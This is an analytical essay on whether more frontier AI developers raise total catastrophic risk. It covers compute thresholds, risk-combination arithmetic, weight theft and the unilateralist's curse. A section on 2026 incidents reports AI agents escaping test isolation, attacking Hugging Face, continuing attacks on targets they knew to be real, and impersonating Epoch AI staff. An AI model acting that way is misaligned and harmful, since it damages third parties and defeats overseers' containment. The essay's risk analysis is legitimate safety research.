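# Does Each Additional Frontier AI Developer Raise Total Catastrophic Risk?

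## Who counts as a frontier developer, and what total risk means

A handful of organisations train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers and officials who worry about these systems disagree on whether the world is safer with few such organisations or many. The catastrophes they fear are people losing control of an AI system, someone using one to make a weapon that kills on the scale of a pandemic, or a small group using one to take power permanently.

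People who favour a small field argue that each added developer creates another chance of a reckless or mistaken release and more pressure on the others to rush. People who favour a larger field argue that other developers can step in when one fails, notice what a competitor has missed or hidden, and keep a single group from holding all the power that AI confers. All of these effects can occur at once, so the dispute is largely about how big each one is. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case of merging every Western project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do), and concludes that the balance of good and bad is "very unclear".

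### Counting the developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability, though it is unclear how close counts as "near".

Lawmakers have tended to define frontier developers by how much computing they use to train a model. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, gives this as one reason regulators increasingly use computing thresholds. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a general-purpose model above that threshold. Later training that adapts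 a finished model counts towards the total, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

Published figures for how many developers cross California's line of 10^26 operations disagree. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says that no models are above the line and that it is several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of models known to have taken more than 10^25 operations, which includes the original GPT-4 from 2023. California's line is therefore at most ten times the compute used to train a model now three years old. An Epoch AI projection, copied on Longterm Wiki, has 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Ten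 models means at most ten developers, and probably fewer, since the leaders release several models each.

Access to hardware provides another way to check the count. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with over 10^25 operations, it began with seven developers known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. That list is now out of date because it omits Anthropic, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated chip use for "five of the world's top frontier AI developers", which implies at least five exist. Five to ten is a fair estimate for the end of 2026, but a loose one, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used to train a model.

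A fixed compute threshold also covers more organisations every year as computing gets cheaper, whether or not they are close to the best. Epoch AI's researchers conclude that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. California has left room to raise its threshold, since the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027, according to PolicyRisk.

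The alternative is to define a frontier developer by how close it comes to the best score on a test of capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a five-point gain for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, which puts it at about 62. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. If a frontier developer is one within five points of the best score, there were two in late October and three in mid-November.

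Arena, another well-known ranking, is based on people's votes between the answers of two anonymous models, which are converted into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in March 2026. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the top ten for 23 to 29 November, with Google in the first three places, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in the other six, leaving no OpenAI model in the top ten.

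| Criterion | Date | Who meets it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | 2026, projected | Not named | Ten at most |
| Within 5 points of the best on the Intelligence Index | 27 October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Within 5 points of the best on the Intelligence Index | 17 November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Within 25 points of the best on Arena | March 2026 | Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI | 4 |
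| Within 25 points of the best on Arena | 23–29 November 2026 | Google, Meta, Anthropic | 3 |

Widening the Arena band to 45 points in November adds two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba. The two counts of three in the table also cover different sets of developers. Arena records what users like, as ITHome cautions, and a model can be dangerous without being likeable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to the dangerous subjects, with 206 tasks in fields that include cybersecurity, biology and chip design, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Even on a single index, the order depends on how much computing the tester lets a model use for each answer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Claude Fable 5.2 loses its lead on the Intelligence Index, and ties at 62, when it runs below its maximum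 setting.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore belong on any reasonable list of frontier developers for the end of 2026. There is a good case for including Meta. Whether to include SpaceXAI (called xAI in the March ranking) and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai depends on where one draws the line.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading developers are very close together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's best model 166 and Anthropic's 164. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap is less than two months of progress.

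The gaps behind them are longer but still short by the standards of most industries. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months over that time, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October.

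These lags are less precise than they look. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should take nearly seven months to close, but the measured lag is four. The method probably explains part of the difference. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in jumps, so matching a follower to the nearest leading model above or below it will overstate or understate the delay, and fitting smooth lines will give a different estimate.

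The choice of tests matters at least as much. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released; the best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind. The revision moved 60 per cent of the index onto tests with private questions or answers. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively, which would inflate their scores on the old version. The new version also contains harder scientific work, where those models are weak, so tuning may not fully explain the wider gap.

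### Catastrophe, and the period over which to count it

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a civilisation, whether through loss of control, misuse, or a seizure of power with the help of AI. SB 53 uses a broader definition, under which a catastrophic risk involves a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which a bad industrial accident could match. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the stricter term "existential" for disasters from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. It divides the sources of danger into malicious use, competitive racing, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Racing and organisational accidents are better treated as causes than as separate disasters, because they ultimately lead to a loss of control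 or a weapon in the wrong hands.

Per-developer risk is the probability that a given developer causes a catastrophe in a stated period. Total catastrophic risk is the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs in that period, from any developer or cause. How the per-developer risks combine depends on whether the developers' failures are linked, and adding them up is generally wrong. Per-developer risk can also change, because the same laboratory may take more or less care when a competitor appears.

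A risk figure is unclear unless we know the period it covers. A steady 1 per cent chance per year is nearly 10 per cent over a decade, so two people can quote figures almost ten times apart and still agree. The period can also affect whether a new developer raises or lowers total risk, and by how much. Suppose a new developer brings dangerous systems forward from 2032 to 2030. This greatly raises total risk over the years to 2031, but it may raise the total over the years to 2050 only a little, by giving others two fewer years to prepare. A comparison between a world with four developers and a world with five has to use the same end date for both.

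### Entry, merger and closure

Going from four developers to three can mean at least three different changes. In a hypothetical field, four equal developers each have 100 units of computing.

| What happens | Developers | Computing in the whole field | Computing per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 400 | 100 |
| Two merge | 3 | 400 | 200 for the merged one, 100 for the others |
| One closes and its chips leave the field | 3 | 300 | 100 |
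| One closes and its rivals take its chips | 3 | 400 | 133 |
| A newcomer brings new chips | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| A newcomer outbids the others for existing chips | 5 | 400 | 80 |

A merger leaves the field's total resources unchanged but doubles the largest share, so the leader may well move faster. Forethought expects pooled computing to speed up development, though bureaucracy and a loss of innovation would slow it. Closing a laboratory reduces the field's resources only if its chips and people leave the field, and its skilled staff can readily move to another laboratory. A newcomer may bring money that nobody would otherwise have spent on AI, or it may hire from existing laboratories and compete for the same chips. The supply of chips is roughly fixed in a given quarter, but Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, so over a few years a newcomer's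 orders can add to the total.

The same reasoning applies to staff as to chips, and partly to security. Forethought observes that some openings for a thief increase with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, while others increase with total size, such as employees and buildings. Merging two laboratories removes the openings created by separate systems but leaves most of those created by employees and buildings.

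### How one more developer can change total risk

A new developer affects total risk most directly through its own chance of causing a catastrophe, which cannot be negative. It may lose control of a system, release one that helps a terrorist, or let somebody steal its model.

An added developer also changes how the others behave, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers total risk. Forethought describes an incentive to build capabilities before competitors do, which can lead projects to neglect safety. It also describes incentives to scrutinise competitors' systems, publish safety research and sell safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

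A newcomer can also carry on if another developer fails or has to stop, and its staff have the expertise and the motive to expose a rival's malpractice. Both benefits are smaller if the developers share a method or a mistaken belief, because the newcomer then fails in the same way as the others.

The last route is the concentration of power. With several developers, customers and governments can turn to someone else, and no one group has sole use of the strongest systems. Forethought's researchers think a single project could more easily keep such systems to itself and build secret loyalties into them.

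Entry is socially excessive when it is profitable for the entrant but leaves society as a whole worse off. This can happen because the entrant counts customers taken from rivals as a gain and ignores most of the danger to other people.

Which organisations to count depends on how a developer affects total risk. A developer's own chance of causing a disaster depends on whether its systems can do great harm, and hardly at all on its distance from the leader. A fixed threshold such as 10^26 training operations is a crude guide to that capacity for harm. Pressure on rivals comes mainly from being close behind them, which the capability indices measure. Exposing a competitor's malpractice requires skill and access to its systems more than the best model, and a company whose product nobody is allowed to buy does little to spread power. Moonshot, a few months behind, might count as a full extra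 developer when adding up each developer's chance of disaster, but only as a fraction of one in the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

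## How separate chances of disaster add up

Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent. Adding the five figures gives 5 per cent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which two developers fail. Each developer avoids causing a catastrophe with probability 0.99, so all five do with probability 0.99^5, or 0.951. Total catastrophic risk is the remaining 4.9 per cent.

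In general, for developers with per-developer risks p1, p2 and so on up to pn:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

An entrant with risk p raises the total by p multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent risk, that chance is 0.951, so a sixth adds just under one percentage point if its risk is 1 per cent and 9.5 points if its risk is 10 per cent.

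| Field | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Five developers at 1% | 4.9% |
| Six developers at 1% | 5.9% |
| Five developers at 1% and one at 10% | 14.4% |
| Four developers at 1% and one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Fifteen developers at 1% | 14.0% |

In the field with one careless developer, closing a careful developer lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point, while cutting the careless developer's risk to 1 per cent lowers it by 8.5 points. When differences in care are this large, the least careful developer matters more than the number of developers. If all developers are about equally careful, their number is the main remaining factor.

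A new developer also adds less risk when the existing risk is already high. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the existing developers carry a 75 per cent risk, a new one with a 10 per cent risk adds only 2.5 percentage points. So, on this argument alone, people who are very pessimistic about today's laboratories have less reason to object to another one than people who think today's laboratories are fairly safe.

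The formula assumes each developer's risk is fixed in advance. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the same formula for the separate parts of one AI deployment, calls it a "naive model", and objects that people react to near misses. If developers catch an AI system trying to do serious harm, they will watch similar systems more closely, and the next attempt is less likely to work. Developers can also react to incidents at other companies. Anthropic searched its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July 2026. To the extent that developers learn from each other's near misses, the formula overstates total risk.

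### Failures that several developers share

Developers may train their systems by the same method, buy from the same supplier or hold the same false belief about what is safe. Any of these can produce a common-cause failure, in which several developers fail for the same reason. The multiplication above then gives the wrong result, because it assumes that failures are independent.

Suppose half of each developer's 1 per cent risk comes from a cause that affects all developers at once, and half from accidents of its own. The chance of avoiding the shared cause is 0.995, and the chance that five developers all avoid their own accidents is 0.995^5. Multiplying the two gives 0.970, so total risk is about 3.0 per cent. If the whole 1 per cent comes from the shared cause, total risk is 1 per cent however many developers there are.

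| Part of each developer's 1% that all share | Five developers | Six developers | Added by the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.95 points |
| Half | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.49 points |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |

Shared weaknesses can raise the total risk. The table holds each developer's risk at 1 per cent and changes only how much of it is shared. If a shared risk of 0.5 per cent is instead added to an independent 1 per cent for each developer, the total for five developers rises from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent.

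The total risk also depends on how likely the shared weakness is to cause a disaster at each developer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone's safety method has a flaw, and a developer with the flaw has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Each developer then faces a 1 per cent risk. The total risk is 4.1 per cent for five developers and 4.7 per cent for six, so the number of developers matters almost as much as if the failures were independent. If the flaw instead has a 2 per cent chance of existing and leads to disaster half the time, each developer still faces a 1 per cent risk, but the total for five is 1.9 per cent and a sixth adds almost nothing.

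The same problem arises when people add up causes of disaster rather than developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered a scenario in which companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Even then, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5 per cent for each of the 24 risks in the study and above 10 per cent for five of them. The total depends heavily on how the risks are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least 78 per cent. If they all came from one underlying cause, it could be little more than 10 per cent.

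*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against racing on the grounds that AI could cause a catastrophe in several credible, independent ways, so the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them. A footnote raises the objection that these possibilities all depend on AI becoming much more capable, so they would all become less likely if progress stalled. The risks from different developers share that dependence, and a developer's chance of disaster over the next five years may depend more on how fast the whole field moves than on anything specific to that developer.

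### What the 2026 incidents indicate about independence

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from four developers gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. This happened during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills, and none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they are the best evidence available on whether different developers' failures have different causes.

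Most of these incidents involved one company, Irregular, which tests unreleased models for several leading developers. It is a Tel Aviv startup with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* A mistake in Irregular's setup left test environments connected to the internet when the developers believed they were sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six, all involving Irregular, in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta's incident came from the same kind of mistake by Irregular. OpenAI also disclosed a case in Irregular's tests. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered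 three companies' systems in May, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* identifies the tester as Irregular.

The most serious incident happened in July, during a test that OpenAI ran without an outside tester. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a California state lawsuit summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

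| Incident | Whose models | Who ran the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from April 2026, disclosed July to September | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Irregular | The connection was open by mistake |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI | The agents broke out of isolation |
| UK tests, disclosed in August | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | The testers allowed access on purpose |

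The British government's AI Security Institute is a second tester shared by several developers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 then took unauthorised actions. A third outside tester, Trajectory Labs, was involved in October, when agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data.

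Four companies had failures. Counted by cause, there was one faulty supplier, one escape at OpenAI and one set of tests with a permissive design, plus the October events. Treating the four companies' announcements as four independent pieces of evidence about how often developers fail would count Irregular's mistake four times.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how narrow the shared mistake was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces every later disclosure to a single test scenario, in which an invented company turned out to share its name with a real website. Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Irregular has a commercial reason to prefer the single-error account, and The Record quotes a critic as saying that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported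 on 7 August that the firm would not say whether other clients were affected, and Google's case came out six weeks later. Still, both companies attribute the incidents mainly to internet access that should not have been available, which is enough to make them a common-cause failure.

The models responded differently to the open connection. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning but kept attacking. A newer, unreleased Anthropic model stopped once it identified its target as real. Google says Gemini also stopped, while OpenAI's model treated its target as part of the simulation, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The faulty setup gave every developer's models the same opportunity to cause harm, and their training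 affected how much they caused. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Its own models differed from one another about as much as one company's models differed from another's.

Very few test runs went wrong. Irregular puts the share below 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's figure is six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But each developer runs thousands of tests, so an event that is rare in any one run becomes fairly likely for the developer. Another Irregular customer would have had a reasonable chance of its own incident, even though the flaw was common to all. The example in which a flaw causes each developer to fail only some of the time describes this better than the example in which everyone fails together.

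These cases concern only one kind of test, so we can't conclude from them that, say, three-quarters of catastrophic risk is common to all developers. A supplier's mistake in setting up a network is also easy to find and fix once somebody looks, and Irregular disabled the test for all its customers at once. A mistaken belief about whether a training method produces obedient systems might be just as widely shared and much harder to notice.

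### Differences in care

The formula gives most weight to the least careful developer, but it is hard to tell which one that is. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found.

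A count of incidents depends on how many tests a company runs, how hard it looks for problems afterwards and whether it discloses them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the only laboratories without a disclosed security lapse. But Irregular had told the company about Google's incidents at the end of July, and Google said nothing in public until a newspaper asked in September. It explained that no harm had resulted. Anthropic searched for incidents and kept finding more. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case on 10 September. Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would have made Google look safest in August, when it already knew of three incidents of its own.

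Specific lapses are better evidence of how careful a developer is than incident totals, which depend on how many incidents people find. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. But comparable evidence isn't available for every developer, so putting the chance of disaster at 1 per cent for one and 10 per cent for another remains a guess.

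There is reason to expect all developers to take too little care. A company that slows down to make its systems safer, or spends heavily on protecting them, bears all of the lost time and money but gets only a small part of the benefit, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out. A developer that is short of money or behind its rivals may find those losses harder to bear, which would make some newcomers less careful than the leaders. The 2026 incidents don't settle whether newcomers are less careful, because the four companies involved are all well established and nobody has searched the newcomers' records in the same way. Developers can also differ because one of them misjudges whether its system is safe.

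### Whether the technology sets the total

So far we have assumed that a new developer adds its own risk without changing anyone else's. The total might instead depend on how capable AI is, with more developers only dividing the same risk into smaller shares.

Hazard rates are easier to combine than probabilities because they can be added across independent developers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines the hazard rate as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the chance of a catastrophe in that year is about 11 per cent. Adding the developers' hazards and converting the sum in this way gives exactly the same result as the formula for total risk.

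*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models one hazard for the whole frontier rather than a separate hazard for each company. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard, and a year of research at the normal pace cuts it to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If development is not slowed at all, the model's probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under these assumptions, an additional developer changes the risk only if it makes capabilities advance faster or changes how much safety research gets done.

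If the total is fixed at 4.9 per cent, five equal developers have a risk of about 1 per cent each. When a sixth enters, each has about 0.83 per cent and the total is still 4.9 per cent. The formula remains correct, but the risk per developer falls with each new entrant, so using the old 1 per cent for all six overstates the total.

Which picture is closer to the truth depends on the type of danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, half of the hazard builds up for as long as dangerous systems exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains that the longer a system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. If a newcomer mostly takes customers from its rivals, total use and this part of the risk change little. The other half comes from each gain in capability. A sixth developer that trains a more powerful system has to make that gain itself, with its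 own staff and its own mistakes, so this half looks much more like an independent risk, though the newcomer may have learnt from those who made the gain earlier.

Misuse risk adds up differently, because a terrorist looking for help needs only one developer whose safeguards fail. A sixth developer with the same safeguards as the other five gives him little he could not already get, but one with much weaker safeguards may give him everything he needs. Here too, the risk depends mostly on the least careful developer and hardly at all on the average.

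### When a thief adds a developer

Somebody who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run and adapt the model without paying to train it. Theft therefore adds an organisation with a near-frontier system even though no new company has entered the field, and the thief has little reason to keep the original safeguards.

The risk of theft makes each developer more dangerous than its own conduct implies. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself and a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, and that any thief would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with them. Theft then adds a 2 per cent risk, twice the developer's own. With five such developers and a different thief each time, total risk rises from 4.9 per cent without theft to 14.0 per cent with it. If the same thief commits every theft, stealing a second model gains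 him little, and the total is 11.3 per cent.

The argument for fewer projects is that attackers have fewer targets. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 22.6 per cent. A single project at the same level of risk would keep the total at 5 per cent, and its risk may be lower. Forethought expects that one project would have more money for security than any of the several it replaced, and access to the government's strongest protection.

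However, Forethought argues that one large project, as a bigger prize, might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before its defences are ready. In the example, stronger attacks would have to make the single project more than four times as likely to be robbed before merging stopped reducing the risk of theft. That is a large increase, but it can't be ruled out, because a government determined to break in is a very different opponent from a criminal group. Separate projects could also become harder to rob without merging, if the government protected them or set strict standards, or if research made good security cheaper. Without such standards, a developer probably won't do enough to protect its weights, because it bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

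Forethought leaves open whether a merger would make theft less likely overall, but distinguishes between weaker and stronger thieves. Weaker groups would probably fail against a single well-defended project. A merger is less likely to keep out China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive than before. Merging is therefore better at reducing the number of groups that get hold of dangerous systems than at protecting an American lead over China. The number of groups may well matter most for total risk, particularly if the weaker thieves are also the more reckless ones.

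With several developers, a thief can choose the one with the poorest security. That developer may not have the best model, but the followers are only months behind the leader, so the thief loses little by stealing a follower's model instead.

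## The unilateralist's curse

Even without theft or carelessness, a group of developers who all want the best for everyone can cause a disaster, because each decides alone and their judgements differ. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make this argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If the argument applies to AI, a new developer can raise total risk even when it is as careful and well-meaning as the rest.

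### The argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Several agents can each take an action that affects everyone.
2. The action happens if any one of them takes it, whatever the others think.
3. Each agent wants to act only if the action would be good overall, and its value is the same whoever takes it.
4. Nobody knows that value for certain. Each agent estimates it with some error and acts if the estimate is positive.

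If the action is harmful, most agents may well see that, but the outcome depends on the agent with the highest estimate of its value. The more agents there are, the further above the truth that estimate is likely to be, so harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

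Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

The unilateralist's curse differs from an accident because the agent acts deliberately, and from recklessness because the agent has honestly weighed the harm to everyone else. It does not require any agent to be optimistic by temperament, since it arises even when overestimates and underestimates of the action's value are equally common.

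### Working the model

Call the true value of the action V*. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is below x. When V* is negative, an agent acts wrongly if its error is larger than −V*, which has probability

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The chance that at least one of N agents acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This has the same form as the formula for total risk, with the chance of misjudging in place of the chance of causing a catastrophe.

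Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent then acts only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that none of five agents acts is 0.841^5, or 0.42, so at least one acts 58 per cent of the time.

| Number of agents | True value −0.5 | True value −1 | True value −2 |
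|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

The curse is strongest when an action's harm is small relative to the errors in agents' estimates of its value, because almost everyone recognises a harm that far exceeds those errors. A release with a value of −10 is as likely to go ahead as one with a value of −1 if the errors are ten times larger, and people's estimates of what a new technology will do can be very wrong. Better evidence helps by reducing the errors. Halving them has the same effect as doubling the harm, so with five agents and a true value of −1, it cuts the chance that at least one acts from 58 to 11 per cent.

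If the true value of acting is −1, a sixth agent raises the chance of action from 58 to 65 per cent, while an eleventh raises it by less than three percentage points. The curse therefore gives more reason to worry about a new developer when there are few developers than when there are many.

### Shared information and vetoes

If the five agents act on the average of their estimates, their errors largely cancel, and the chance of wrongly taking an action worth −1 falls from 58 to 1.3 per cent. A majority vote does nearly as well, at 3.1 per cent, and doesn't require the agents to explain their reasoning. A group's average estimate is often good, but the curse arises because the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken.

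Agents can also share some errors, for example because they rely on the same flawed study. The number of agents then matters less. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all five, somebody acts 41 per cent of the time, but the group's judgement is no better.

The reverse problem arises when any one agent can block an action that needs everybody's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, so if five agents each have a veto, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks an action worth +1.

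An agreement to withhold a dangerous type of model may work only if every developer joins. If so, on these assumptions, a sixth developer raises the chance that a good agreement fails from 58 to 65 per cent. Requiring every developer's consent before any release would nearly eliminate harmful releases, because five developers would all misjudge a release worth −1 only once in 10,000 cases. But it would also block most releases worth +1.

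### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, an agent acting for the common good who could take or block an action alone should do so less readily, to the point where the group acts neither too often nor too rarely. They suggest three ways to apply it.

Agents can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Consulting the others can also be dangerous, because a laboratory can't ask its rivals whether to publish a hazardous method without revealing something about it. Even after seeing the same evidence, they may still disagree.

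Agents who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. Each asks what the action would be worth if its estimate were the highest in the group, much as an experienced bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before an agent acts, assuming that true values are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If four agents use a threshold of 1, an action worth −1 goes ahead 9 per cent of the time instead of 50, and one worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. But an agent needs to know roughly how many others there are and how common good actions are, and few people could do the calculation even if they knew both.

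The last way is for agents to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, reduces the chance of a wrong action to that of a single agent. Better rules are to follow existing laws and institutions, to hold a majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, to act only if one thinks the majority would approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

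It is unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who once judged an action harmful may have stopped acquiring the means to take it, so a vote among those who can act leaves out some of the strongest opponents. This could be a serious problem for AI, since people who think the most capable systems are too dangerous to build are unlikely to found a company that builds them. A vote also achieves little if one developer intends to release its model regardless of the result.

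### Objections and replies

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse often does much damage, because institutions already guard against it. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets benefit when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. A single city is unlikely to start altering the world's climate, because countries have learnt to negotiate over such things.

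However, Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three. Institutions learn from past problems, and there may be no past problem like future AI. Regulation in 2026 still had large gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not yet cover open models. If that is right, the reviews miss open releases, which are the hardest to undo.

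*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse depends on agents being irrational. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others would all have acted on favourable evidence, their inaction means that their evidence was unfavourable, and a rational agent should hold back even if its own evidence is favourable. But if every agent always held back, the others' inaction would carry no information, and each agent would again have reason to trust its own evidence. The stable result is that agents act on favourable evidence only some of the time.

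Suppose 15 agents each have evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time, good and bad actions are equally likely, and the two kinds of mistake are equally costly. In equilibrium, an agent with favourable evidence acts about 15 per cent of the time. When the action is harmful, somebody takes it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if all agents simply follow their own evidence. When the action is good, nobody takes it 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so rational agents avoid much of the curse but still do far worse than agents who vote.

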